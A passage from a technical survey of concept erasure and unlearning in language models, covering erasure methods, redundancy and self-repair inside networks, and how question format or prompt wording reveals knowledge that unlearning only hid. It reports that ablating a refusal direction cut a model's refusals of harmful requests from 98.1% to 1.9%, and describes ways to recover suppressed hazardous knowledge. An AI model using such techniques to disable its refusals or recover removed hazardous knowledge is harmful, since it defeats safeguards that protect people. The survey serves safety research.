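This is zero only if tubes and collapsed lungs are unrelated, or if the embedding no longer carries a linear signal of the diagnosis. An eraser that preserves the diagnosis can therefore hide the tube overall or within each diagnosis, but not both. He and colleagues offer a version of LEACE that hides it within each diagnosis and recovers most of the diagnostic accuracy that ordinary LEACE loses. But this version needs a label for each group, and a developer can't label prompts by cues that nobody has thought of.

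### Erasure against nonlinear predictors

One way to handle nonlinear predictors is to turn them into linear ones. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two vectors. It equals the dot product of longer vectors, whose coordinates are features computed from the originals. If the features are squares and products of the coordinates, (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5) both become (2.25, 2.25, −2.25). The two leftover cues now point the same way, so deleting one direction in the larger space removes both.

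In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to erase gender from word embeddings. They erased a direction in a kernel's feature space and trained a network to produce ordinary vectors that matched the result. Before the erasure, predictors with every kernel they tried identified a word's gender with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, predictors with the same kernel as the eraser averaged between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel (chance is about 50%). But predictors with a different kernel often did almost as well as before. When the eraser used a polynomial kernel, a predictor using a polynomial kernel with different settings still got 98%. A small neural network got 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used.

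So gender was not encoded in a single form that the right kernel could isolate. The experiment also shows how much the measured success of erasure depends on the test. One test measured whether men's and women's names lie closer to words for science or for art. Every erasure cut that association by about half, from 1.56 to around 0.74, and linear erasure did as well as the others.

#### Bounds on perfect erasure

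Perfect erasure means that the edited representation contains no information about the concept at all, so that even an ideal predictor can only guess. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a limit on how much other information can survive. Write X for the original representation, X' for the edited one and C for the concept. If I(X'; C) = 0, then

I(X'; X) ≤ H(X | C)

where H(X | C) is the uncertainty about the original representation that remains once the concept is known. The argument is that an edit computed from X alone can't add information about C. All the information that X' carries about X is therefore information beyond the concept, and there are only H(X | C) bits of that.

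Suppose there are four equally likely representations, two for "yes" and two for "no". Together they carry 2 bits of information, and the concept accounts for 1 of them. Merging the first "yes" with the first "no", and the second "yes" with the second "no", keeps 1 bit and removes all information about the concept. This is the least information that perfect erasure can remove, and it is achievable here because the probabilities are split the same way within each group. If one group were split 50–50 and the other 90–10, perfect erasure would still be possible, but it would remove more information than the concept accounts for.

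The result assumes a finite set of representations, none of which occurs in both groups, and constructing the best-case edit requires knowing their probabilities. These conditions are plausible for a table of English words but much less so for a language model's activations, which depend on the entire prompt. The bound also concerns only the number of bits kept, so an edit could keep every permitted bit but scramble the representation so badly that the model's later layers couldn't use it.

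#### LEOPARD

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keep the edit simple and delete more directions. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a projection that makes the groups' full distributions match, not just their means. It measures the mismatch with a kernel-based distance that is zero only if the distributions are identical. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. The better version applies a form of LEACE first, because the search alone handles strong linear signals poorly.

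They tested it on short biographies that the language model BERT had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. A small neural network could identify the person's gender from these vectors with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. With only 150 dimensions left, accuracy on gender fell to 55.9%, but accuracy on the person's occupation also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions left, both fell to 54.1%.

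LEACE needs to delete only one direction to stop every linear predictor on the same kind of concept, whereas LEOPARD deleted 618 and a small network still performed slightly better than chance. LEOPARD's results vary between datasets. For gender in word embeddings, it reduced prediction accuracy from 100% to 51.8% while preserving most of the similarities between words. On tweets labeled by dialect, it did worse than two earlier methods that use nonlinear edits.

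#### MANCE

Newer methods make nonlinear edits and try to limit how much useful information is lost. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, erase a concept gradually and track this loss. They find that the loss is smaller for the representations of more capable models, which keep different concepts better separated.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) is based on the idea that natural text produces activations in only a thin region of the activation space, so an edit that moves an activation out of this region probably damages other information. The method trains a small neural network to predict the concept, then finds the change to each activation that would weaken that prediction. It keeps only the part of the change along directions in which neighboring natural activations vary, and takes a small step.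 Every eight rounds it trains a new network, because removing the easiest signal can expose another one. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and another quick edit that reduces differences in spread between the two groups.

Avitan and colleagues tested the methods on 13 language models and three concepts: gender, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the safety of a response. For each concept they chose a control, such as profession for gender, and limited how far a method could lower accuracy on the control. The table shows how many percentage points above chance a newly trained neural network scored when predicting the erased concept. It also shows how often each method brought that score within half a point of chance, counting only the cases in which the method stayed within the limit.

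| Method | Excess accuracy, control loses at most 1 point | Cases at chance | Excess accuracy, control loses at most 5 points | Cases at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

The averages leave out cases in which a method broke the limit, so the 1.6 for MANCE++ comes from a somewhat easier set, but it is still a large improvement. A version that took steps of similar size without staying near natural activations left 5.7 points at the tighter limit and 10.0 at the looser one, which supports the idea behind the method. Gender, which is correlated with profession, was the hardest concept to remove without harming the control, while linear methods had already reduced sycophancy to chance.

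These measurements are good results for removal, but they don't guarantee it. One small neural network guided the erasure and another evaluated it, and Ravfogel and colleagues had found that protection against one kind of predictor may not carry over to another. The tests also covered only one middle layer of each model, and they checked what a predictor could recover there, not what the model would write. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a guarantee against nonlinear predictors. Its method trains an encoder to produce output that is independent of the concept but still lets a decoder reconstruct the original when given the concept's value. The guarantee depends on how closely training achieves that independence.

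### When two features share a direction

The difficulty so far has been that one concept can have several directions. Several features can also share one direction, because networks represent more features than they have dimensions. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied how this sharing affects removal, using a network small enough to trace each feature's contribution exactly.

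The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input has 16 features, each present 10% of the time. An encoder compresses them into four numbers, and a decoder uses those numbers to compute an output for each feature. Finally, the decoder adds a fixed number called a bias to each output and replaces negative results with zero. Samanta and colleagues wanted to remove one feature, the target, and keep the other 15. In the main experiments, they placed the target and one other feature, its partner, in exactly opposite directions.

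#### The cost of separating overlapping features

Let u and v be vectors of length one along the partner's and the target's directions, and let ρ = u·v be their overlap. Ordinary ablation of v leaves the partner with only √(1 − ρ²) of its length. A linear edit P that deletes the target (Pv = 0) and leaves the partner exactly as it was (Pu = u) must satisfy

‖P‖ ≥ 1 / √(1 − ρ²)

where ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which P stretches any vector. The reason is that once v is gone, all that remains of u is a piece of length √(1 − ρ²), and P has to stretch that piece back to length one. It stretches any noise along the same direction too. At an overlap of 0.5 the factor is only 1.15, but at 0.9 it is 2.3 and at 0.99 it is 7.1. If the two directions coincide or are opposite, no linear edit can delete one and keep the other.

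LEACE had this side effect in 30 networks with opposite features. Samanta and colleagues measured detection of the target as the probability that an input containing it scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. LEACE reduced this from 0.853 to 0.502, as intended, but it also more than doubled the average squared error on the partner feature, from 0.0203 to 0.0440. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees equal means and a small average change but doesn't limit the error on any particular other feature.

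Such pairs also arose when Samanta and colleagues let the encoder learn its own directions. The target and partner ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs when they occurred independently, and in 48% when they never occurred together.

#### Frozen and trainable encoders

Training can avoid harming the partner. Samanta and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the decoder with an added penalty on the target's output. Detection fell to 0.504 and the partner's error didn't change. Judged by the network's outputs, this training removed the target more cleanly than LEACE did.

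Training had only hidden the target, which still raised its own score inside the decoder. But training had lowered the bias so far that the score nearly always came out negative and the output was zero. When Samanta and colleagues restored that one bias to its saved value, detection rose to 0.820, but the recovery was partial. In a larger set of 100 networks, the restored output caught 36% of the inputs that contained the target, at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms.

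They also tried taking the absolute value of the hidden score, which only looked like a recovery. The target's output became large again, but it was even larger when only the partner was present, and detection scored 0.159, far worse than chance. This change would have passed a test that used only inputs containing the target.

With a trainable encoder, the target's contribution to the four compressed numbers shrank in length from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias now gave 0.501. The score of a linear predictor that read the four numbers directly fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

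The penalty on the target wasn't needed for this. Starting from networks with a hidden target, Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, and the target's contribution shrank to 0.0025 anyway. When they repeated this with the target absent from every input, the contribution stayed at exactly 0.2. The target was interfering with the other outputs, and training removed the interference. Under simplifying assumptions they derive the cost of the interference as

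extra loss = (σ²/n) · vᵀHv

Here v is now the target's contribution at its actual length, σ² is the target's variance, n is the number of features, and H measures how strongly the retained outputs respond to each direction. The penalty is never negative, so training shrinks v in the directions that affect the retained outputs.

Some information survived the suppression. A more flexible predictor, built from decision trees, still detected the target with a score of 0.72, down from 0.93 before. Adding a little noise to the compressed numbers lowered the score to about 0.50, so the remaining information was weak and easily disrupted.

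This is encouraging for removal by retraining, because it suggests that a retain loss can help erase the target if training is allowed to change the layers that encode it. But the derivation requires the target to be independent of everything retained, and cue redundancy means that it isn't. If a retained feature is correlated with the target, the target's contribution helps to predict that feature, so keeping part of it can lower the retain loss. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge this and didn't test correlated features. Their networks are also tiny, and other designs behaved differently. With a smoother function in the last step, suppression made the outputs much smaller but left detection almost unchanged at 0.851.

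### Ablation as an unlearning method

Dang and colleagues, whose forget loss imitates ablation, bring ablation and unlearning together in full-sized language models. Besides ablating truthfulness in Zephyr-7B, they tried other models and other directions, with these results in percent:

| Model | Ablated direction | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Truthfulness | 55.7 → 29.7 | 59.6 → 50.2 |
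| Mistral-7B | Sentiment | 55.7 → 30.8 | 59.6 → 45.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal | 58.7 → 38.4 | 63.8 → 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Step-by-step reasoning | 64.4 → 45.9 | 71.8 → 54.0 |

Scores on hazardous knowledge fell a long way, in two cases to near the 25% expected from guessing, but general ability scores also fell by 9 to 18 points. Adding a direction worked better than ablating one. Training Mistral-7B toward activations with an added truthfulness direction lowered its WMDP score to 25.0% and left its MMLU score at 53.0%.

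None of these directions represents hazardous knowledge, so the experiment doesn't test whether such knowledge has its own direction that a developer could delete. The ablations did damage the abilities they were named after. Llama-3-8B refused 98.1% of a set of harmful requests before the refusal ablation and 1.9% after it, a change that makes misuse easier. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems with step-by-step prompting fell from 36.4% to 1.3% after ablation.

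Dang and colleagues also steered Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B along the truthfulness direction at inference time, without retraining them. Ablating the direction this way made the models less truthful but didn't selectively remove the hazardous knowledge. As the intervention got stronger, WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. The selective forgetting came from retraining the weights, and Dang and colleagues concede that even this may be "superficial masking", that is, suppression.

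## Backup and distributed encodings inside the network

Premise 2 of the argument is that a model carries information from different cues along separate routes. Two cues can lie along different directions at one layer, but a route also runs through many attention heads and layers, and some of these might do the same job as others. Researchers test this by disabling a component and measuring how much the output changes, which is often less than they expected. Only some of the reasons for this smaller change support premise 2.

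### Redundant, distributed and recomputed signals

Suppose that when someone asks about the lighthouse on Orrin, three attention heads each raise the model's score for "green", the right answer, while the score for "white" is fixed at 1.5. The model gives the answer with the higher score. In a redundant encoding, any one of the heads can raise the score for "green" above 1.5 by itself. In a distributed encoding, each head adds only part of the score, and it takes several of them to get above 1.5.

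| Heads disabled | Redundant: each head adds 2 | Distributed: each head adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 (green) | 3 (green) |
| 1 | 4 (green) | 2 (green) |
| 2 | 2 (green) | 1 (white) |
| 3 | 0 (white) | 0 (white) |

Disabling one of the three heads changes neither model's answer, and disabling all three changes both. The models' answers differ only when two heads are disabled. A fact that survives the loss of any one component may therefore be encoded redundantly or in a distributed way. The difference matters to a developer trying to remove the fact, because removing most of a distributed encoding can be enough, while a redundant encoding survives until every part is removed.

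Later layers can also restore a deleted signal. Suppose a developer deletes the color from the vector at the last token in layer 10. In layer 11, an attention head can still copy the color from the vector at the word "lighthouse". Deleting the color at every token would prevent this, and retraining the weights that compute the color might too. A signal that returns after a temporary deletion at one point is a problem for directional ablation at a single layer, but it is weaker evidence against unlearning, which changes the weights.

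### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for backups in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it the beginnings of factual sentences, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). Each layer of the model has a block of attention heads and a block of neurons. A neuron computes a number from the current vector, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream.

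"The Hydra Effect" measured each block's importance in two ways. A block's direct effect is how much its own output raises the score of the model's top answer. The second measure is how far that score drops when the block's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect. It ought to be at least as large, because disabling a block removes its direct effect and may also disrupt later blocks that depend on it.

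In two examples that McGrath and colleagues show in detail, disabling one block of attention heads caused the attention block in layer 20 to raise the answer's score by much more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Most other attention blocks hardly changed, but several late blocks of neurons that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. The compensation was only partial, and on average the score still fell.

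The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to form. Compensation can evidently arise without it. But the experiment doesn't show whether layer 20 replaced the missing information, which would give later layers another way to access the fact, or only restored some of the lost score.

### Measuring self-repair

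Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token. Replacing the head's output with its output on an unrelated text brings its direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the token's score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3 of the loss, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

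They measured this in models of several families and sizes, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, and found self-repair in many heads, especially in later layers. The repair was incomplete and erratic. When the same head was removed, the rest of the network might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so that the model predicted the second token better without the head. A developer therefore can't assume that the network will restore a fixed share of whatever is deleted.

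Part of the repair comes from simple arithmetic at the end of the network. Before computing its final scores, the model divides the last vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Disabling a head tends to shorten the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining scores grow:

change in score = (S/S' − 1) × original score + (S/S') × change in direct effect

Here S is the divisor before the head is disabled and S' the divisor afterwards. If the correct token's score was 15 and S/S' is 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in the divisor is enough to produce the example above, in which disabling a head that contributes 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. The effect only amplifies what other components were already contributing, including their support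 for wrong answers, so it doesn't give the model a second encoding of anything.

Another part comes from small sets of neurons that partly cancel the head's output and stop doing so when the head is disabled. The neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt.

### Counterweights

These canceling neurons may account for much of what looks like repair. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score and a later neuron always subtracts 0.3 in response. If a researcher disables the head, the neuron's subtraction disappears too, and the score falls by 0.2. The formula gives 0.3 of self-repair even though no other component has taken over the head's work. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call such a neuron a counterweight and argue that counterweights are already active before anyone disables a component.

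Deletion alone can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on after a loss, because it compares only two states, with the component and without it. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied a component's signal gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict by their measure. They then varied the dose of the core's signal, written λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is the same for a true statement and its false counterpart, and at −1 each statement gets the other's signal.

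For each later component, they fitted its contribution to the right verdict with a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The contribution of a backup that switches on would stay flat until the core's signal fell below some level, then rise. A counterweight's contribution has a negative slope γ throughout, so it grows steadily as the core's signal weakens. Of the 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays, which pass the core's signal on. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two further doses, typically to within 9% of a component's range. The strength of a component's response also correlated with the alignment between its weights and the core's output, and this alignment can be calculated without running the model.

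They also retested GPT-2 Small, an older model, on the task where researchers first found backup heads. In this task, the model must work out which of two names completes a sentence. Seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights. In the true-or-false task, the change of divisor explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked for this effect, far below Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate for ordinary text.

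This is good evidence against a special emergency response, at least for these tasks. But the same data suggest that much of the information travels outside the core. In Llama-3-8B, the combined margin for the right verdicts was 7.78 normally and 3.67 with the core's signal reversed. If the total changes linearly, as the individual contributions roughly do, it would be about 5.7 with the core neutral, and the model would still usually be right without any signal from its most important neuron. That is what premise 2 requires, and it doesn't depend on any component changing its behavior after the removal.

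The experiment also shows why setting a component to zero can mislead. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 for true statements and 2 for false ones, with a neutral value of 3. Setting the activation to zero removes the difference, but it also pushes every verdict toward "false". Directional ablation also sets a component to zero, regardless of its neutral value. A model might then answer wrongly because the ablation has biased it, even though other components still carry the information. Ahmad and colleagues tested one kind of question and read the answer at one token, so it is unknown how common counterweights are in longer answers.

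### Redundancy in different models

The amount of redundancy varies between models, even on the same task. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave models recolored pictures, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what color this strawberry was or what color a strawberry usually is. The second question requires the model to ignore the picture and answer from memory. They looked for attention heads that influence whether the model uses the picture or its memory, and disabled them, first as a group and then one at a time, on examples where the model had answered both questions correctly.

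| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Remembered answers that changed when the whole group was disabled | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Share of those that no single head could change | 85.5% | 35.3% |
| Remembered answers that the most influential head changed alone | 9.4% | 58.7% |

Lietzow and colleagues interpret the 85.5% as a sign of distributed encoding rather than duplication. Even when disabling one head left the answer unchanged, it cut the remembered answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, which suggests that each head contributes a share. They didn't test whether any one head would be enough with the others disabled, so some duplication remains possible. A developer who tried to remove knowledge by finding and disabling one head would largely succeed in PaliGemma 3B, where losing that head changes most of the answers, but would achieve very little in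 Qwen-VL 7B.

The experiment also has two cues to a color, the picture and the model's memory. Across five models, disabling the group changed 68% to 96% of the remembered answers but at most 7.5% of the answers about the picture. This suggests that the two cues take partly separate routes, unlike the names and colleges in the hiring study, which seemed to share a direction. The separation isn't complete, because when the researchers looked for important heads by changing the picture instead of the question, 61% of the heads they found were also important for the choice between picture and memory. The two questions also differ in wording, so some of the heads may respond to the wording and carry no information about color.

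#### One direction in 29 models

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measured how much of a concept a single direction carries. For 17 concepts in 29 models, Henry took the difference between the average activations of sentences that express the concept and sentences that don't, and deleted that direction. Henry then measured how well separated the two groups were at the model's last layer, using the distance between their averages divided by the typical spread within each group. Deleting the concept direction reduced this separation by 66.3% on average, while deleting a random direction reduced it by 0.07%.

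Deleting one direction removed most of the separation, but about a third remained. The true share remaining is probably somewhat higher, because the average excludes 21 of the 493 combinations of model and concept, and deletion didn't reduce the separation at all in those 21. Most of them came from two GPT-2 models, where deletion often increased the separation.

Later layers can rebuild a deleted difference, so what remained after the deletion did not necessarily come from a duplicate. A concept's direction also changes considerably between layers. Henry takes the direction from one layer and deletes it at the next, where it may no longer match the concept well.

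Henry also tried deleting a concept at several depths at once, in 42 cases across three models. If the extra sites held backups, deleting at all of them should work better than deleting at the best one. It did in 13 of 16 cases in Qwen2.5-7B, but in none of the 26 cases in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. One possible reason is that the first deletion changes the activations that later layers receive, so directions fitted on the intact model no longer match. The best single site was the deepest in 40 of the 42 cases, as expected if later layers rebuild the concept, since a late deletion leaves fewer layers to do so. Henry measured only activations and didn't test whether the models' answers changed.

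#### The same signal in many layers

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) report what they call "redundant encoding" across layers in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. Their detector tests whether a model saw a passage during training by comparing the model's activations with and without the passage in the prompt, using one number from each of 9 to 23 layers. They measured the probability that the detector gives a seen passage a higher score than an unseen one. Leaving out any single layer changed this probability by less than 0.007.

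Neighboring layers, however, will carry similar signals because they share one residual stream. A detector that loses its reading at layer 15 still has readings at layers 14 and 16, but all three come from the same stream, so removing the signal at one layer can also remove it from later layers. The right test is to damage the signal inside the model and then measure it at later layers.

The effect of adding noise at one layer differed sharply between models. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, noise in layer 6 cut the detector's score by 0.300. In Llama-3.1-8B, noise in layer 28 cut it by only 0.001, and noise in all the layers from 25 to 31 cut it by 0.021. Noise in Llama's first eight layers lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.57, which is close to chance. Llama's later layers therefore carry a signal that is hard to disrupt, but that signal depends on the early layers. But noise that early damages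 almost everything the model computes, so the drop doesn't identify a specific channel that a developer could remove without harm.

Replacing the activation at the last token with the one from a run without the passage changed the detector's score by less than 0.01. Yu and colleagues suggest that later layers recover the signal after this change but cannot do so when noise is added at every token. If so, the later layers recompute the signal from the other tokens, which still hold what the model has read. This signal only indicates whether the model has seen a text before, and a specific fact may behave differently.

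### Facts stored in several sets of neurons

Research on where models store facts has found evidence of true duplication. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023), Chen, Cao and colleagues estimated which neurons a model relies on to complete a given factual statement. They found that different neurons could store the same fact and called them degenerate knowledge neurons, borrowing "degenerate" from biology, where it describes different parts that can do the same job. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024), they extended the idea to whole sets of neurons. The model can still express the fact as long as one set works, and loses it when all the sets are suppressed, as in the middle column of the lighthouse table.

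For a fact stored like this, a removal that finds only one set will fail even if it deletes that set perfectly. It is unknown how many hazardous facts have such duplicates. The result also depends on a method that estimates each neuron's influence, and the later work on counterweights suggests that suppressing one set could have little effect because a counterweight has become less active, not because a second set holds a copy. A duplicate is convincingly shown when the model can still produce the fact with only that set remaining.

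A model can also relearn a removed concept even if it had no working duplicate of it. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned the neurons most closely associated with a concept from small language models, then trained the models further. Performance recovered quickly, and the concept reappeared partly in neurons that had already responded to similar meanings. More advanced concepts moved to earlier layers.

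This differs from self-repair, which happens within a single run of a model whose weights stay fixed. Pruning harmed these models at first, so the remaining neurons were not sufficient without further training. That training may also have taught the models the concept afresh, so it is hard to say how much they had kept. The same problem arises when models relearn hazardous knowledge. But the reuse of neurons with similar meanings suggests that models can rebuild a concept from related knowledge.

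### What single-purpose neurons would change

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata argues that many researchers have been mostly wrong to assume that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that nobody could therefore remove one concept by disabling the neurons that carry it.

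The new estimates come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. The percentages also depend on what counts as one job. Other work supports the argument, however. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to untangle activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others, concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

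If some neurons represent only one feature, there is one less obstacle to deleting knowledge. When two features share a direction, deleting one damages the other, as in the small networks that Samanta and colleagues studied. Disabling a neuron that represents only one feature does less damage to other features, and a developer can find such a neuron by looking at what it does.

Even if each neuron carries only one concept, a network can be redundant because several neurons can carry the same concept. Suppose a model has two neurons that only raise the score of "green" when the text is about Orrin's lighthouse. Disabling either one leaves the other. Cammarata's research on image models includes a milder case. A small network may have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has many neurons for particular kinds of car. Each of these neurons is easy to interpret, but someone who wants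 to remove the concept of cars from the larger network has more of them to find.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled facts through several interpretable paths. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

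Their work also suggests that disabling a clean neuron can affect more than one fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only adds the name "John", but it does so both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. A developer who disabled it to remove one fact would weaken the other, and might not fully remove either if other neurons also contribute.

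Being able to read neurons should at least make it easier to check whether knowledge has been removed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models after unlearning and found that most of the methods appeared to have hidden the hazardous knowledge rather than removed it. But larger models may have many more neurons to check. When Goodfire kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in a model's selected blocks for each token, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. That count covers everything a model uses to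 predict a token, so it doesn't show how many of those neurons carry the same fact.

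## How wording and context in the prompt change what an unlearned model reveals

A cue in the prompt can help an unlearned model by evoking a memory left in its weights or by supplying the missing knowledge. Suppose a user asks for the color of Orrin's lighthouse and mentions the name of its keeper. Someone who has never heard of Orrin learns nothing about the color from the name. If the name helps the model answer "green", it has evoked a memory, which shows that the removal was incomplete. The remark about sailors and pine trees supplies the knowledge instead, because anyone could infer the color from it, so a correct answer after that remark does not show that the removal was incomplete.

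Many prompts both supply information and evoke knowledge the model retains. Comparing the unlearned model with a never-taught one helps to separate the two effects. Suppose the remark about the pines raises the never-taught model's accuracy from 50% to 80% and the unlearned model's from 50% to 90%. The remark itself accounts for 30 points of the unlearned model's gain, and the other 10 suggest that the model retains some of the knowledge. Multiple-choice questions can also have both effects, since they supply the right answer as one of the options and may evoke it.

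### One fact in three question formats

The simplest way to check whether an unlearned model still retains a fact is to ask for it in another format. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, give the example of a model that no longer says when Stephen King was born but still picks 1947 from a list of years. They call this form-dependent bias and tested for it with facts about 200 famous people.

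The study compared four methods on a Llama 3 model. Rejection tuning and direct preference optimization train on question-and-answer pairs and teach the model to say it doesn't know. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization train on ordinary text about the person and make that text less probable. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that the model assigned to the correct answer.

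| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 46.1 | 77.5 | 71.5 |
| Rejection tuning | 19.3 | 51.1 | 67.4 |
| Direct preference optimization | 23.5 | 56.3 | 68.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5 | 39.5 | 57.2 |
| Negative preference optimization | 24.5 | 36.1 | 57.5 |

Rejection tuning cut the probability by 58% on direct questions, which resemble its training data, but by less than 6% on multiple-choice questions. This gap is expected, because the method teaches a response to one kind of request. Gradient ascent cut the probability by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions but by only 20% on multiple choice. Ye and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice answer is a letter, and the training had never made any letter less probable. The method had suppressed certain words, but much of the link between the person and the fact survived.

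Some of the multiple-choice score comes from ruling out implausible options. A model that retained only the fact that King was an established novelist by the 1980s could eliminate 2004 as his birth year. Measuring this effect would require a model never trained on text about these people, and none exists because famous people appear throughout the training data. But guessing can't easily explain why the scores after rejection tuning stayed so close to the original ones.

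Ye and colleagues propose changing the weights so that the name "Stephen King" activates the model's concept of someone else. All three formats name the person, so this change can affect all three, and the method produced more consistent forgetting across formats than older methods did. It might not work on a question that describes King without naming him, or on a multi-step question in which he is only an intermediate step.

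One question format can also hide knowledge that another reveals. Shone and Dunlap, who found that most unlearning methods hide hazardous knowledge, examined publicly available models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP. A Chinese press report on their study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives figures for 23 such models. Some scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter. When the researchers dropped the letters and compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. Multiple choice exposed the most knowledge in the experiment with famous people but concealed some here, so a developer can't rely on one format as the strictest test.

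### Facts with many connections

If related facts can act as cues, well-connected facts should be harder to remove. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this on the Harry Potter books and on US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. For each subject they drew a network of people, places and other entities, linking those that appear together in the source texts. They then gave each prompt an entanglement score:

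score = sum over named entities n of freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n)

Here freq(n) is how often the prompt names n, and hops(n) is the number of links between n and the nearest central figure. A prompt that names one central figure and one person two links away scores 1 + 0.85² = 1.72. The score depends only on the prompt's wording and rises as the prompt includes more connected names, so it is only a rough guide to how the model stores the fact.

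Shah and colleagues applied two unlearning methods to four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. One method, WHP, retrains the model to continue passages about the subject with generic text. The other combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on the retain set. Before unlearning, the models answered correctly more often when the prompt had a higher score, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After WHP, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent, they were negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, ranging from −0.14 to −0.25.

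To check whether the wording caused the difference, they rewrote 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts for each subject. They raised a score, for example, by replacing a pronoun with a character's name, and lowered it by doing the opposite. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after rewriting.

| Change to the prompt | After WHP | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Score raised | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
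| Score lowered | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

The extra names may have supplied information as well as helping the models recall it. A question about a particular bill is easier than one about "the legislation", even for a reader who has forgotten the senator involved. But supplied information should also have helped the models trained with gradient ascent, and they did worse, so the names' effect evidently depended on how the model had been unlearned.

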